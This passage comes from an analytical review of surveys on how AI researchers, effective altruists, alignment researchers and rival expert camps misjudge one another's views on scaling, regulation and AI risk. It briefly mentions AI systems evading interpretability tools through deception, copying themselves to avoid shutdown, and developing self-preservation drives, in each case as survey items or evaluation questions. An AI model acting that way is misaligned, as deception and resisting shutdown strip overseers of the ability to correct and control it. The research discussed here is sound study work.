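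None of this shows who was right about scaling. Michael and colleagues mention a method that Prelec and colleagues published in 2017 for finding the correct answer among a crowd's responses. It picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which here would favor the skeptics. But the method works best on factual questions that a well-informed minority can already answer, and its record on forecasts is mixed, so Michael and colleagues did not treat their results as a guide to the truth.

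### The regulation question

Only one of the 32 statements was about government regulation. Of those who took a side, 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average prediction was 35%. Rescaling would have moved the prediction up, to 45%, so it cannot explain an error in the other direction. If respondents did pull their guesses toward 50% with g = 0.5, their underlying impression was that only about 22% of the field favored regulation. (By the same arithmetic, the excellent prediction on catastrophe would come from an impression of about 26% and a pull toward the middle that happened to correct it. The survey can't show whether that happened.)

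However, the 6-point error is small enough that it could come from the survey's sample rather than from misjudgment. Even a random sample of about 300 people would leave the 41% uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way, and this sample was not random. If supporters of regulation were 1.3 times as likely as opponents to take the survey, the true figure for the field would be about 35% and the average prediction would be right.

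The statement was also loosely worded. Michael and colleagues meant it to cover any regulation, but respondents asked whether it included general laws, such as those on data privacy, and some wanted to answer separately for development and deployment.

### Individual guesses were much worse than the average

The average prediction about regulation was only modestly wrong because it combined very low guesses from a large minority with guesses from the majority that were, on average, a little too high. Almost a third of respondents (31%) predicted that no more than 20% of their colleagues would favor regulation. If we count those predictions as 10%, the rest must have averaged about 46%, slightly above the actual figure. On neighboring disciplines, only 11% of respondents chose the correct range. Predictions about scaling also varied widely.

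The first version of the paper, from August 2022, compares individual respondents' errors by how confident they said they were in their predictions. Michael and colleagues found that the "slightly confident" were the most accurate, wrong by 18.5 points on average. The "completely confident", about 5% of the sample, were the least accurate, wrong by 20.9 points. Greater confidence did not go with greater accuracy, but the top group was too small to conclude that confident researchers are worse judges of their field.

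Those errors are large. If Michael and colleagues scored each guess at the midpoint of its bucket, as they did for the averages, a respondent who always chose the right bucket would have been off by about 5 points. One who chose 40–60% for every question would have been off by about 17 points, a smaller error than that of any confidence group.

The averages did better, with a typical error of 12 points, because individual mistakes in opposite directions partly canceled out. They tracked actual agreement fairly well across the 32 statements, with a correlation of about 0.8 on the log-odds scale. NLP researchers' average guess of how many colleagues worry about catastrophe was right, but an individual researcher who plans a talk or a paper around her own impression of the field may be far off.

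### Buckets, denominators and the sample

The use of buckets can't explain the large errors. Average predictions could only fall between 10% and 90%, but actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, so an accurate average was always possible. Using the midpoint of each bucket can shift an average by at most 10 points. Even if every respondent had meant the bottom of the chosen bucket, the average prediction for scaling would have been 37%, still 20 points too high. The buckets could account for the 6-point error on regulation.

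The mismatch of denominators is also less of a problem than the paper's methods section implies, because the survey form asked only about "those on the agree/disagree spectrum", meaning people who took a side. Respondents who missed that wording would have made little difference to the main finding. Fewer than 20% of respondents declined to take a side on any one statement, and counting them would lower actual agreement with the scaling claim, making the overestimate larger. However, counting them could lower support for regulation to as little as 33%, which would turn the underestimate into a slight overestimate.

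The more serious weakness is that the 327 respondents may not represent the field. The 47% prediction on scaling would be right about the whole field only if people who rejected the claim were more than four times as likely to take the survey as people who accepted it. Some bias of this kind is likely, because only 22% of respondents worked in industry, which Michael and colleagues associate with scaling, and respondents may have pictured a field with more industry researchers. But a fourfold difference seems too large. The survey offers a partial check in its question on neighboring disciplines, where 68% of industry respondents and 85% of academics agreed. Both figures are well above the average prediction of 53%, so changing the proportions of the two groups would not remove the error.

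A skewed sample can also make a prediction look more accurate than it was. On average, respondents predicted that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could understand language, and 51% did. But 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, so the prediction might have been further off with fewer US respondents.

Michael and colleagues add that some respondents may have answered partly to signal that they were for or against a known camp. They argue that the comparison between predicted and actual answers is still valid, because respondents were predicting those same public answers.

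### Later surveys of AI experts

No one seems to have repeated the NLP survey. AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers about the future of the technology, once invited its blog's readers to guess the median answers to one of its surveys before it published the results. But this *Metasurvey* was an informal game, and the readers who guessed did not have to be AI researchers.

Two 2025 surveys come closer, but on a different subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts about computer systems that have experiences of their own. It asked them to estimate what proportion of citizens will believe such systems exist ten years after the first one is created, and to predict their peers' median answer. Experts in AI research and policy predicted 53.9%, and the actual median was 57.5%. The other three groups, which included professional forecasters and specialists in digital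 minds, also guessed too low, by 4 to 8 points. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. Rescaling with g = 0.5 would turn 57.5% into about 54%, so the gap may not reflect an error about AI experts in particular.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers predicted their own group's forecasts of when an AI system with subjective experience will exist. Their accuracy depended on the question's format. Asked for the probability that such a system will exist by 2034, the researchers gave a median of 25%, but their predictions of the group's answer averaged 44%, with a median of 50%. Asked for the year by which the probability reaches 50%, they gave a median of 2050, and the median prediction was also 2050. Much of the 19-point error in the first version may come from the format, because unsure people can choose the obvious middle of a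 percentage scale, which a calendar lacks. With g = 0.5, rescaling would account for about 12 of those points.

Neither survey asked about regulation. The 35% from 2022 appears to be the most recent figure for what AI researchers believe about their own field's support for regulation.

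## Effective altruists and alignment researchers predicting their own communities

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and focus mainly on global health, animal welfare and reducing risks to humanity's survival. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and many of them are also effective altruists. AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, surveyed both communities in early 2024 and published the results that May in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. As in the NLP survey, respondents guessed only their own community's views, so the surveys don't show what effective altruists believe alignment researchers think, or the reverse.

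### How the surveys worked

About 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers took part in AE Studio's surveys. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Researchers were eligible if they had current funding for alignment work, and effective altruists were eligible if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The effective altruists' survey was meant for those who did not do technical alignment work.

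Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or from "very unpromising" to "very promising" for causes and research directions. They first saw each statement as "I think X" and later as "I think the community as a whole believes X". Unlike the NLP researchers, they did not estimate what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

### Effective altruists on AI risk and the far future

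Effective altruists rated work on AI and existential risk 3.84 out of 5 on average, but predicted that the community would rate it 4.43. Most found AI risk "somewhat promising" and expected the community to find it "very promising". They also expected AI risk to rank at the top, along with existential risk in general, but they themselves rated global health, animal welfare and work on choosing between causes higher.

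AE Studio reports the two averages for "AI risk and general existential risk", which were separate items, without explaining whether it combined them. The accompanying statistical test suggests that it did not simply pool the answers. The test pairs every actual rating with every predicted one and counts the pairs in which the actual rating is higher, with ties counting as half. The reported count is 14,264, or about 23% of all pairs if there were 250 ratings of each kind. Pooling the two items would give 500 of each kind, and the same count would be about 6% of pairs, which is far too low for averages only 0.6 apart. The averages therefore probably describe either one item or each person's average over the two. The choice may not matter much, since AE Studio later noted that opinions on the two items had very similar distributions.

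Rescaling can't explain this error, because it would have pulled predictions toward 3, the middle of the scale. Rounding accounts for up to 0.16 of the 0.59 points, because a respondent who knew that the true average was 3.84 would have had to choose 4.

The survey also asked about longtermism, roughly the view that people trying to do good should give the most weight to their actions' effects on the far future. About 25% of respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. Between 25 and 30% called the movement's past shift toward such causes positive, and about 35% disagreed. AE Studio reports that the community predicted more than 40% agreement on both questions. Given how the questions were worded, this figure must be the share of respondents who said that the community as a whole agreed, not an estimate of the share of members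 who agreed.

Suppose 60% of a community support a pause in AI development and every member knows it. If asked whether the community supports a pause, all of them will say yes. A survey would then show 100% predicting support and only 60% supporting a pause, although nobody has made a mistake. The same problem affects the survey's finding that effective altruists overestimated how much their community values high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. Respondents picked the single quality they thought makes a person most effective, then the one they thought the community would pick. If intelligence had been the most popular choice with only 20% of the votes, everyone in a perfectly informed community would still have predicted it.

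This doesn't explain the result on longtermist focus. More than 40% agreed, even though more respondents opposed that focus than favored it. Anyone who knew that most of those with a view were opposed, and who took the question to be about a typical member, had no reason to agree.

### Alignment researchers on timelines and progress

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the distributions for most of the alignment results and gives few percentages. In the table, "capabilities" research means work that makes AI systems more powerful.

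| Subject | Respondents' own opinion | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | That it was coming |
| Capabilities and alignment work as "mutually exclusive goals" | Mostly disagreed | Agreement |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Optimistic, or at least not pessimistic | Pessimism |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | Over 55% in favor | A lukewarm response |
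| Most promising research directions | Testing models and studying their inner workings first, theoretical work last | The same order |

The optimism in the third row was limited, since the same researchers generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Two respondents complained that the questions about capabilities were unclear. One question was whether researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of advancing capabilities, which could mean almost all alignment research or only the work most likely to help build stronger models.

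Berg and colleagues describe the paired questions as a way to look for results like the false consensus effect. But in the first three rows, researchers attributed to their community roughly the opposite of what most of them thought. Pluralistic ignorance is a better description, if the respondents represent the field. Testing for false consensus would require splitting the predictions by respondents' own opinions. The published results don't do this, but AE Studio has put the anonymized answers online with its *alignment survey dashboard*, so others could run the test.

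Respondents ranked research directions accurately, so they were not generally ignorant of their field. Perhaps they could see what their colleagues work on from papers and job openings, but learned about colleagues' expectations for AGI mainly from the colleagues who discussed them. The surveys contain no evidence for or against this explanation.

### Support for a pause

More than 60% of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This is the closest item in the two surveys to a question about regulation. AE Studio's description of its method suggests that respondents also judged the community's view on such statements, but for this one it reports only their own opinions, so the result can't show whether supporters of a pause think they are alone.

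The statement also combines two policies, slowing AI development and stopping it. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that a person might want the first without the second. Cameron Berg, who led the write-up, agreed that the statement could not separate the two, but said the aim was to find out whether researchers thought the current pace was acceptable. The statement also doesn't mention governments, so a researcher who wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily could have agreed with it.

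### Whose view is the community's view?

AE Studio noticed that the causes with the most funding matched effective altruists' predictions of their community's views better than their own ratings. Its explanation is that major funders such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave heavily to work on AI risk, considered existential risk much more important than ordinary members did, and that members mistook the funders' priorities for the community's. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Testing it would require at least asking respondents how they thought the money was distributed and checking whether those who thought more of it went to AI risk also predicted that the community would rate AI risk higher.

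Another possible explanation is that the question was ambiguous and many respondents may have made no error. "The community as a whole believes" can refer to what the average member thinks, what the movement's leaders think, or its organizations' public positions. A member who thought that most effective altruists preferred global health, but that the leading organizations put AI first, could reasonably have answered "very promising" for AI risk. The match with funding would then show only that respondents knew what those organizations supported.

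The same ambiguity affects the alignment survey. According to AE Studio's summary of the written answers, which it produced with a language model, respondents described a small, insular community strongly influenced by a few thought leaders. A respondent who sees the community this way might answer a question about its view of AGI by recalling what those leaders had said. The NLP survey largely avoided this problem by defining the group.

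AE Studio acknowledged part of the difficulty and suggested that a future survey let people predict the whole distribution of answers. That would also fix a mismatch in the plots of the results, which compare the spread of individual opinions with the spread of guesses about the community. These spreads should differ even when everyone guesses correctly. If half of a community strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, well-informed members would all choose the middle of the scale, even though nobody held that opinion.

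### The dispute over the sample

David Moss, who leads survey work at the research organization Rethink Priorities, questioned in the comments on AE Studio's post whether the respondents represented effective altruism. In his organization's larger surveys, respondents across the whole movement had ranked global poverty only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare well behind both. The most engaged members, including more than 500 who worked at effective altruist organizations, had ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest.

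Berg replied that his survey had reached actively involved people and asked a different question. His respondents could rate every cause "very promising", whereas the Rethink Priorities surveys asked how the movement should prioritize its resources. He also pointed out that those surveys were two to four years old, and that a newer one had found complaints about too much focus on AI. Moss answered that the complaints came from a minority, and that he saw the movement as divided between two camps rather than as having little enthusiasm for longtermism. The post's original heading called effective altruists' views on longtermism lukewarm, but the post now describes the group as "not collectively aligned" on it.

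Moss was disputing what effective altruists think, but his objection matters just as much for the finding that they misjudge their community's opinions. Berg noted that respondents' predictions looked more like the earlier Rethink Priorities results than like the respondents' own opinions. He offered this as a check on his findings, but the same pattern would also appear if the predictions were about right and the sample was unusual.

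The sample may be unrepresentative. AE Studio left out people who work on technical alignment, which removed many of the members most likely to favor AI work, while the respondents were presumably predicting the views of a community that includes them. The donations also suggest a skew away from long-term causes. Of the 164 eligible effective altruists whose choices AE Studio lists, 81 gave their $40 to animal charities or an animal welfare fund, and 22 gave to organizations working on long-term or catastrophic risks. People may choose a charity for reasons other than their ranking of causes, but half is a large share. A moderate skew would be enough to change the result on longtermist focus. If supporters were a little over half as likely as opponents to end up in the sample, the two sides would be equally large in the movement.

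It is also unclear how active the respondents were. In the comments on the recruitment post, *Survey for EAs* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Hodgeson, 2024), Berg told a volunteer who fell short of the five-hour threshold that his answers would still count. The 164 donations cover about two thirds of the sample. The remaining respondents fell short of the threshold or answered after the donations stopped on March 9.

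In the LessWrong comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a reader who had abandoned the survey partway raised a separate objection to the alignment sample, guessing that the survey had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. Berg replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. He also listed some two dozen organizations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The funding figure is good evidence against the suggestion that respondents were hobbyists. The list is weaker evidence of a balanced sample, because an organization needed only one respondent to appear on it. Of the 93 researchers whose donations AE Studio lists, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, a training program for newcomers. Berg attributed this to the camp's public appeal for funds, and only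 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

Seniority seems to affect opinion. A commenter who filtered the AE Studio data found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. If respondents pictured established researchers when they guessed what the community thought, but the sample consisted largely of newcomers, that difference could explain some of their apparent errors. Berg says the main results hold up when the data are filtered by criteria such as experience. This makes it less likely that the mix of respondents caused the errors, but filtering can't account for senior researchers who never took the survey.

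### Later polls

No later survey seems to have repeated the paired questions for either community. The answers about AGI within five years are probably the most out of date, since that period began in early 2024. Rethink Priorities' next survey of the movement, announced in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), again covered which causes members wanted to prioritize, so it provides some evidence about whether their own opinions have changed.

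A newer poll by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, is a poor guide to whether opinions have changed. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports the answers of a panel of 14 researchers and 1,444 votes on 15 statements from a wider public on the EA Forum. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will evade tools for studying their inner workings. AE Studio's researchers had ranked work on such tools among the most promising areas. But the people and the question were different, and someone can think a line of research is promising while expecting it to fail against a deceptive system. A commenter also pointed out that about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, which is far from typical of alignment research.

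When CaML announced a further round of polling, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the organizers mentioned that many people they had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands. At least some of those people must be wrong, but CaML asked respondents only for their own opinions, not for guesses about the community's.

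## Rival camps of AI experts and what they believe about each other

The NLP survey and AE Studio's surveys asked people about their own communities, but experts also have beliefs about rival camps. Two divides among experts have drawn a lot of comment. The first is between AI ethics researchers, who stress harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions, and AI safety researchers, who stress the risk of a catastrophe from more advanced systems. The second is between forecasters who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and specialists who think it is a serious possibility. There is good evidence that the forecasters and specialists disagree, and some evidence that ethics and safety researchers work separately. There is much less evidence on how accurately any of these groups would guess the others' opinions.

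### What ethics and safety researchers say about each other

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who work on AI's present harms objected that it focused too much on speculative risks. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) starts from this dispute and lists each camp's complaints about the other.

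They say ethics researchers describe the safety camp as a closed circle of affluent, highly educated white men who care too little about harms to minorities. One of their sources is a 2023 essay by the linguist Emily Bender, who argued that elites are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. On this view, elites worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would affect them.

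Safety researchers complain that the other camp dismisses the possibility of uncontrollable AI without giving sound arguments. Bristow and colleagues cite the blogger Scott Alexander and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for this complaint. They also cite Steven Byrnes, who argued in the title of a 2023 post that complaints about one AI problem distracting from another are a thinly disguised fight over status and politics.

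Bender and Byrnes both make claims about motives, which a survey can't easily check. But some of the complaints imply guesses about opinions. If safety researchers care little about present harms, few of them should call biased policing software a serious problem, and if ethics researchers dismiss uncontrollable AI, few of them should call it likely. Bristow and colleagues analyzed the debate without polling either camp or asking it to estimate the other's answers.

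Their analysis suggests that one of the guesses is about right and the other is doubtful. They think the camps really disagree about uncontrollable AI, which safety researchers expect to become possible eventually and ethics researchers consider negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. But they also find that both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policy proposals. An ethics researcher who assumed that safety researchers had no interest in regulating today's systems would probably be wrong, though nobody knows how many ethics researchers assume this.

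Readers can't check all of this, because Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, citing the sensitivity of the topic. They also chose not to name the people from both camps who commented on the draft.

A survey on this question would need careful wording. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while ethics researchers use it more broadly, including for threats to a particular community's existence.

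### Separate co-authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by the average score of their papers. In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same camp.

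The separation is probably less sharp than this figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the authors in the network as "mixed", meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. But the published figures for safety authors (73.5% of links inside the camp), ethics authors (68.2%) and the whole network (83.1%) fit together exactly if every author is in one camp or the other, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned the mixed authors to a side. They must have done so to find any links between the camps, because a paper counts toward the score of everyone who wrote it. A person with only safety papers therefore can't have written one with a person who has only ethics papers.

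The method also creates some of the clustering itself. A safety paper written by two people moves both of their scores toward safety, which makes them more likely to end up in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found that chance could not explain it. But shuffling also breaks the link between a shared paper and its authors' scores, so the comparison doesn't correct for this effect.

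Other results in the paper show a more modest divide. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels are assigned at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, compared with 52.9% under random labels, so most of that concentration would exist in this network even if there were no camps.

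Separation makes misperception more likely, since a researcher who never works with the other camp has to learn about it from its papers, its open letters and her own colleagues. But Roytburg and Miller can't measure misperception, because their data cover who writes with whom and not what researchers believe about each other. Researchers who have never met could still judge each other's opinions well from published work, and co-authors could go years without discussing extinction. Roytburg and Miller also point out that co-authorship misses other intellectual exchange, such as reading and citing.

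### Whether there are two camps at all

Bristow and colleagues call the two-camp picture a false binary, and describe the two stereotypes only because people use them in public debate. The camps overlap and disagree internally. The two-camp picture also leaves out many groups with a stake in AI, including open-source developers, security professionals, regulators, and "e/acc", the movement that wants AI development to go faster. People also disagree about many separate questions, such as whether recent systems are a major advance and whether open models are dangerous. Their answers may correlate with the ethics–safety divide, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

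The large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data supports this, though only for what people write about. The 2023 open letter is also hard to explain as a conflict between two hostile camps. Bristow and colleagues use it to illustrate the conflict, but Roytburg and Miller treat the broad support for a moratorium as evidence that the camps share a critique of unconstrained AI.

The camps are not clean categories, but they still have real disagreements. Bristow and colleagues accept that they differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that this affects how each thinks money and regulation should be directed. They also think the camps have different values. Safety research mostly tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. People misjudge the camps when they exaggerate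 these differences or assume that everyone in a camp holds all of its stereotypical views, not when they believe the differences exist.

Bristow and colleagues also say that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and they fear that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling. This is close to a claim of perceived polarization, but it remains a plausible hypothesis without measurements of both how far apart the camps are and how far apart they think they are. It would also be hard to test because the boundaries of the camps are unclear. An ethics researcher asked about "AI safety researchers" might picture philosophers who write about superintelligence or engineers who test chatbots.

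### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people in the ethics camp believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument and cite several articles for it, including one by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Ethics researchers could understand safety researchers' views perfectly and still be wrong about this, because the argument is about the effects of what safety researchers say.

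For an AI governance course project in 2023, Daniel Friedrich ran a survey experiment on students to test whether drawing attention to AI safety affects support for work on AI ethics. Students for whom he made AI safety more salient reported more support for solving the problems usually labeled AI ethics. Across the sample, students who worried more about one set of problems also tended to worry more about the other. Friedrich concluded that the two causes are allies rather than rivals in communication with the public.

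The experiment is some evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that more concern about one problem means less about another. But public concern is a small part of what worries the ethics camp. According to Bristow and colleagues, the camp's complaint is that talk of extinction distracts regulators, academics and funders. A student can rate both bias and extinction "very important", but foundations have limited money and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. Students may also react differently from the officials and journalists the ethics camp has in mind, and an effect measured in one survey may not last.

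If the positive correlation also held among researchers, ethics researchers would usually be wrong to infer that someone who fears extinction cares little about bias. But Friedrich's respondents were students. Researchers have chosen a specialty and compete for funding, so they may well differ.

### Forecasters who predicted each other's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) came closer to asking one group of experts about another in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

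Participants had repeated chances to learn what the others thought. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's results, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for a second discussion, and finally everyone saw the forecasts and discussions of other groups. People could revise their forecasts after every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few of them changed their minds, even though they were paid to persuade one another.

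Participants predicted other participants' predictions, which FRI calls "intersubjective" forecasts. FRI explored paying bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and made accurate intersubjective forecasts, because it wanted to know whether these skills are an early sign of reliability on questions that won't resolve for decades. The tournament collected these second-order beliefs to judge forecasters, not to study how the two groups see each other.

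The bonus doesn't show how accurate the predictions were. Even a good overall score wouldn't show that the groups understood each other, because a superforecaster could do well by predicting other superforecasters. To measure how much the groups misjudged each other, researchers would need each group's predictions about the other, recorded before the groups merged. After the merger, an accurate prediction might only show that someone had read the discussion.

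Percentage points would also be a poor unit for the error. If an AI expert guessed that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 2%, he would be off by less than 2 points but would have overestimated the figure by a factor of five. Comparing odds, as Landy and colleagues do in their work on rescaling, would show the mistake better.

Neither group's forecasting record so far justifies dismissing the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. The scores measure how well each group forecasts events, which a group can do well while misjudging its rivals.

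### Eight weeks of talking to the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the groups had failed to converge because they did not understand each other's arguments. FRI ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 partly to test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

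The project had 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved concerned participants. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk beforehand. Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

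The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
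| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The difference between the two medians shrank by about 5 points, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Six of them did so, but three of the six said it was because governments and the public were increasingly responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. The skeptics' median rose slightly, while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

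Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the two sides nevertheless understood each other well. In a final survey, they asked participants for the three best arguments put forward by each side, then compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with the ones the other side attributed to it. Skeptics had argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and the concerned participants attributed all of these arguments to them. Skeptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned participants were impressed by the speed of recent progress, thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem, and expected commercial and political incentives to make developers careless.

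The two camps differed on at least one of the best arguments for concern. Skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to choose the argument that we should take precautions against extremely dangerous scenarios even if they are unlikely. Most concerned participants did not think the scenario in question was especially unlikely, so they had less need of that argument. The skeptics may have slightly misread their opponents, or they may have picked the argument they found most convincing themselves, since the survey asked for the "best" ones.

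The lists are evidence of how well participants understood the other camp's reasons, but they don't show whether a skeptic would have guessed 25% for the median concerned participant before the project began. The researchers themselves also judged whether the lists matched. A stricter test would ask outsiders to tell a skeptic's own case from a concerned participant's version of it, without knowing who had written which. Because the survey came at the end, it shows what participants understood by then but not how much they had learned. The skeptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament.

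Some participants said that the other group had misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. There is also a little evidence of meta-perception in the narrow sense of a belief about how the other side sees one's own. A skeptic with the alias Blake summarized the case for concern in his opponents' voice and had them complain about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". It is unknown whether many of the concerned participants saw the skeptics that way.

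### Understanding is not agreement

By the end of the project, participants could state each other's case but still differed by a factor of more than 100 on the central question. Misunderstanding each other's arguments therefore can't be the main cause of disagreement in this group. Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences, with skeptics assuming that the world usually changes slowly and distrusting long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction.

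The two groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't usually end in agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

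The table shows that the skeptics were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century. Many of them also described themselves as concerned about risks from advanced AI. One said that they considered a 1% risk high, and another wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. People outside the project who see only the skeptics' headline figure of 0.12% could easily misjudge them, and might conclude that they expect AI to stay weak or see no need for action. The project doesn't show how many skeptics would support a particular law, but it does show that a low estimate of the risk is a poor guide to someone's opinion on regulation.

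These errors could also affect what experts think about AI risk. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about that risk. If experts treat their colleagues' opinions as evidence, false beliefs about those opinions will mislead them about the risk.

### What skeptics know about the case for concern

The participants in FRI's project were unusually well informed. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a less selected group of 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, after emailing 1,090. He asked how well they knew four AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

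Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match the results.) Only 33% had as little knowledge of the alignment problem. Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation of −0.23 is weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

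Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data leave other explanations open. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and the sample included a few safety researchers, who know the terms from their work. Some of the comparisons also rest on very few people. Only 23% of the sample knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). Of that group, 15%, or about four people, agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

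Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but in the FRI project, a much stronger one, the median skeptic spent 80 hours and ended with a risk estimate of 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some AI researchers aren't worried, but it doesn't explain the skeptics who know them.

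People can also know and accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. A safety researcher who inferred from the 63% figure that most colleagues in machine learning reject the idea would be wrong about this sample.

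He might also be wrong to assume that experts who think catastrophic risks are overstated see no need for concern about them. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is nearly half of those who called the risks overstated.

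Field did not ask respondents to estimate anyone else's answers. The closest he came was an open question about the top misconception regarding catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the tendency to rule catastrophe out as impossible. Some people do hold these views, but his survey didn't measure how common each respondent thought the view was among the experts who disagreed with them.

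## AI researchers and the public

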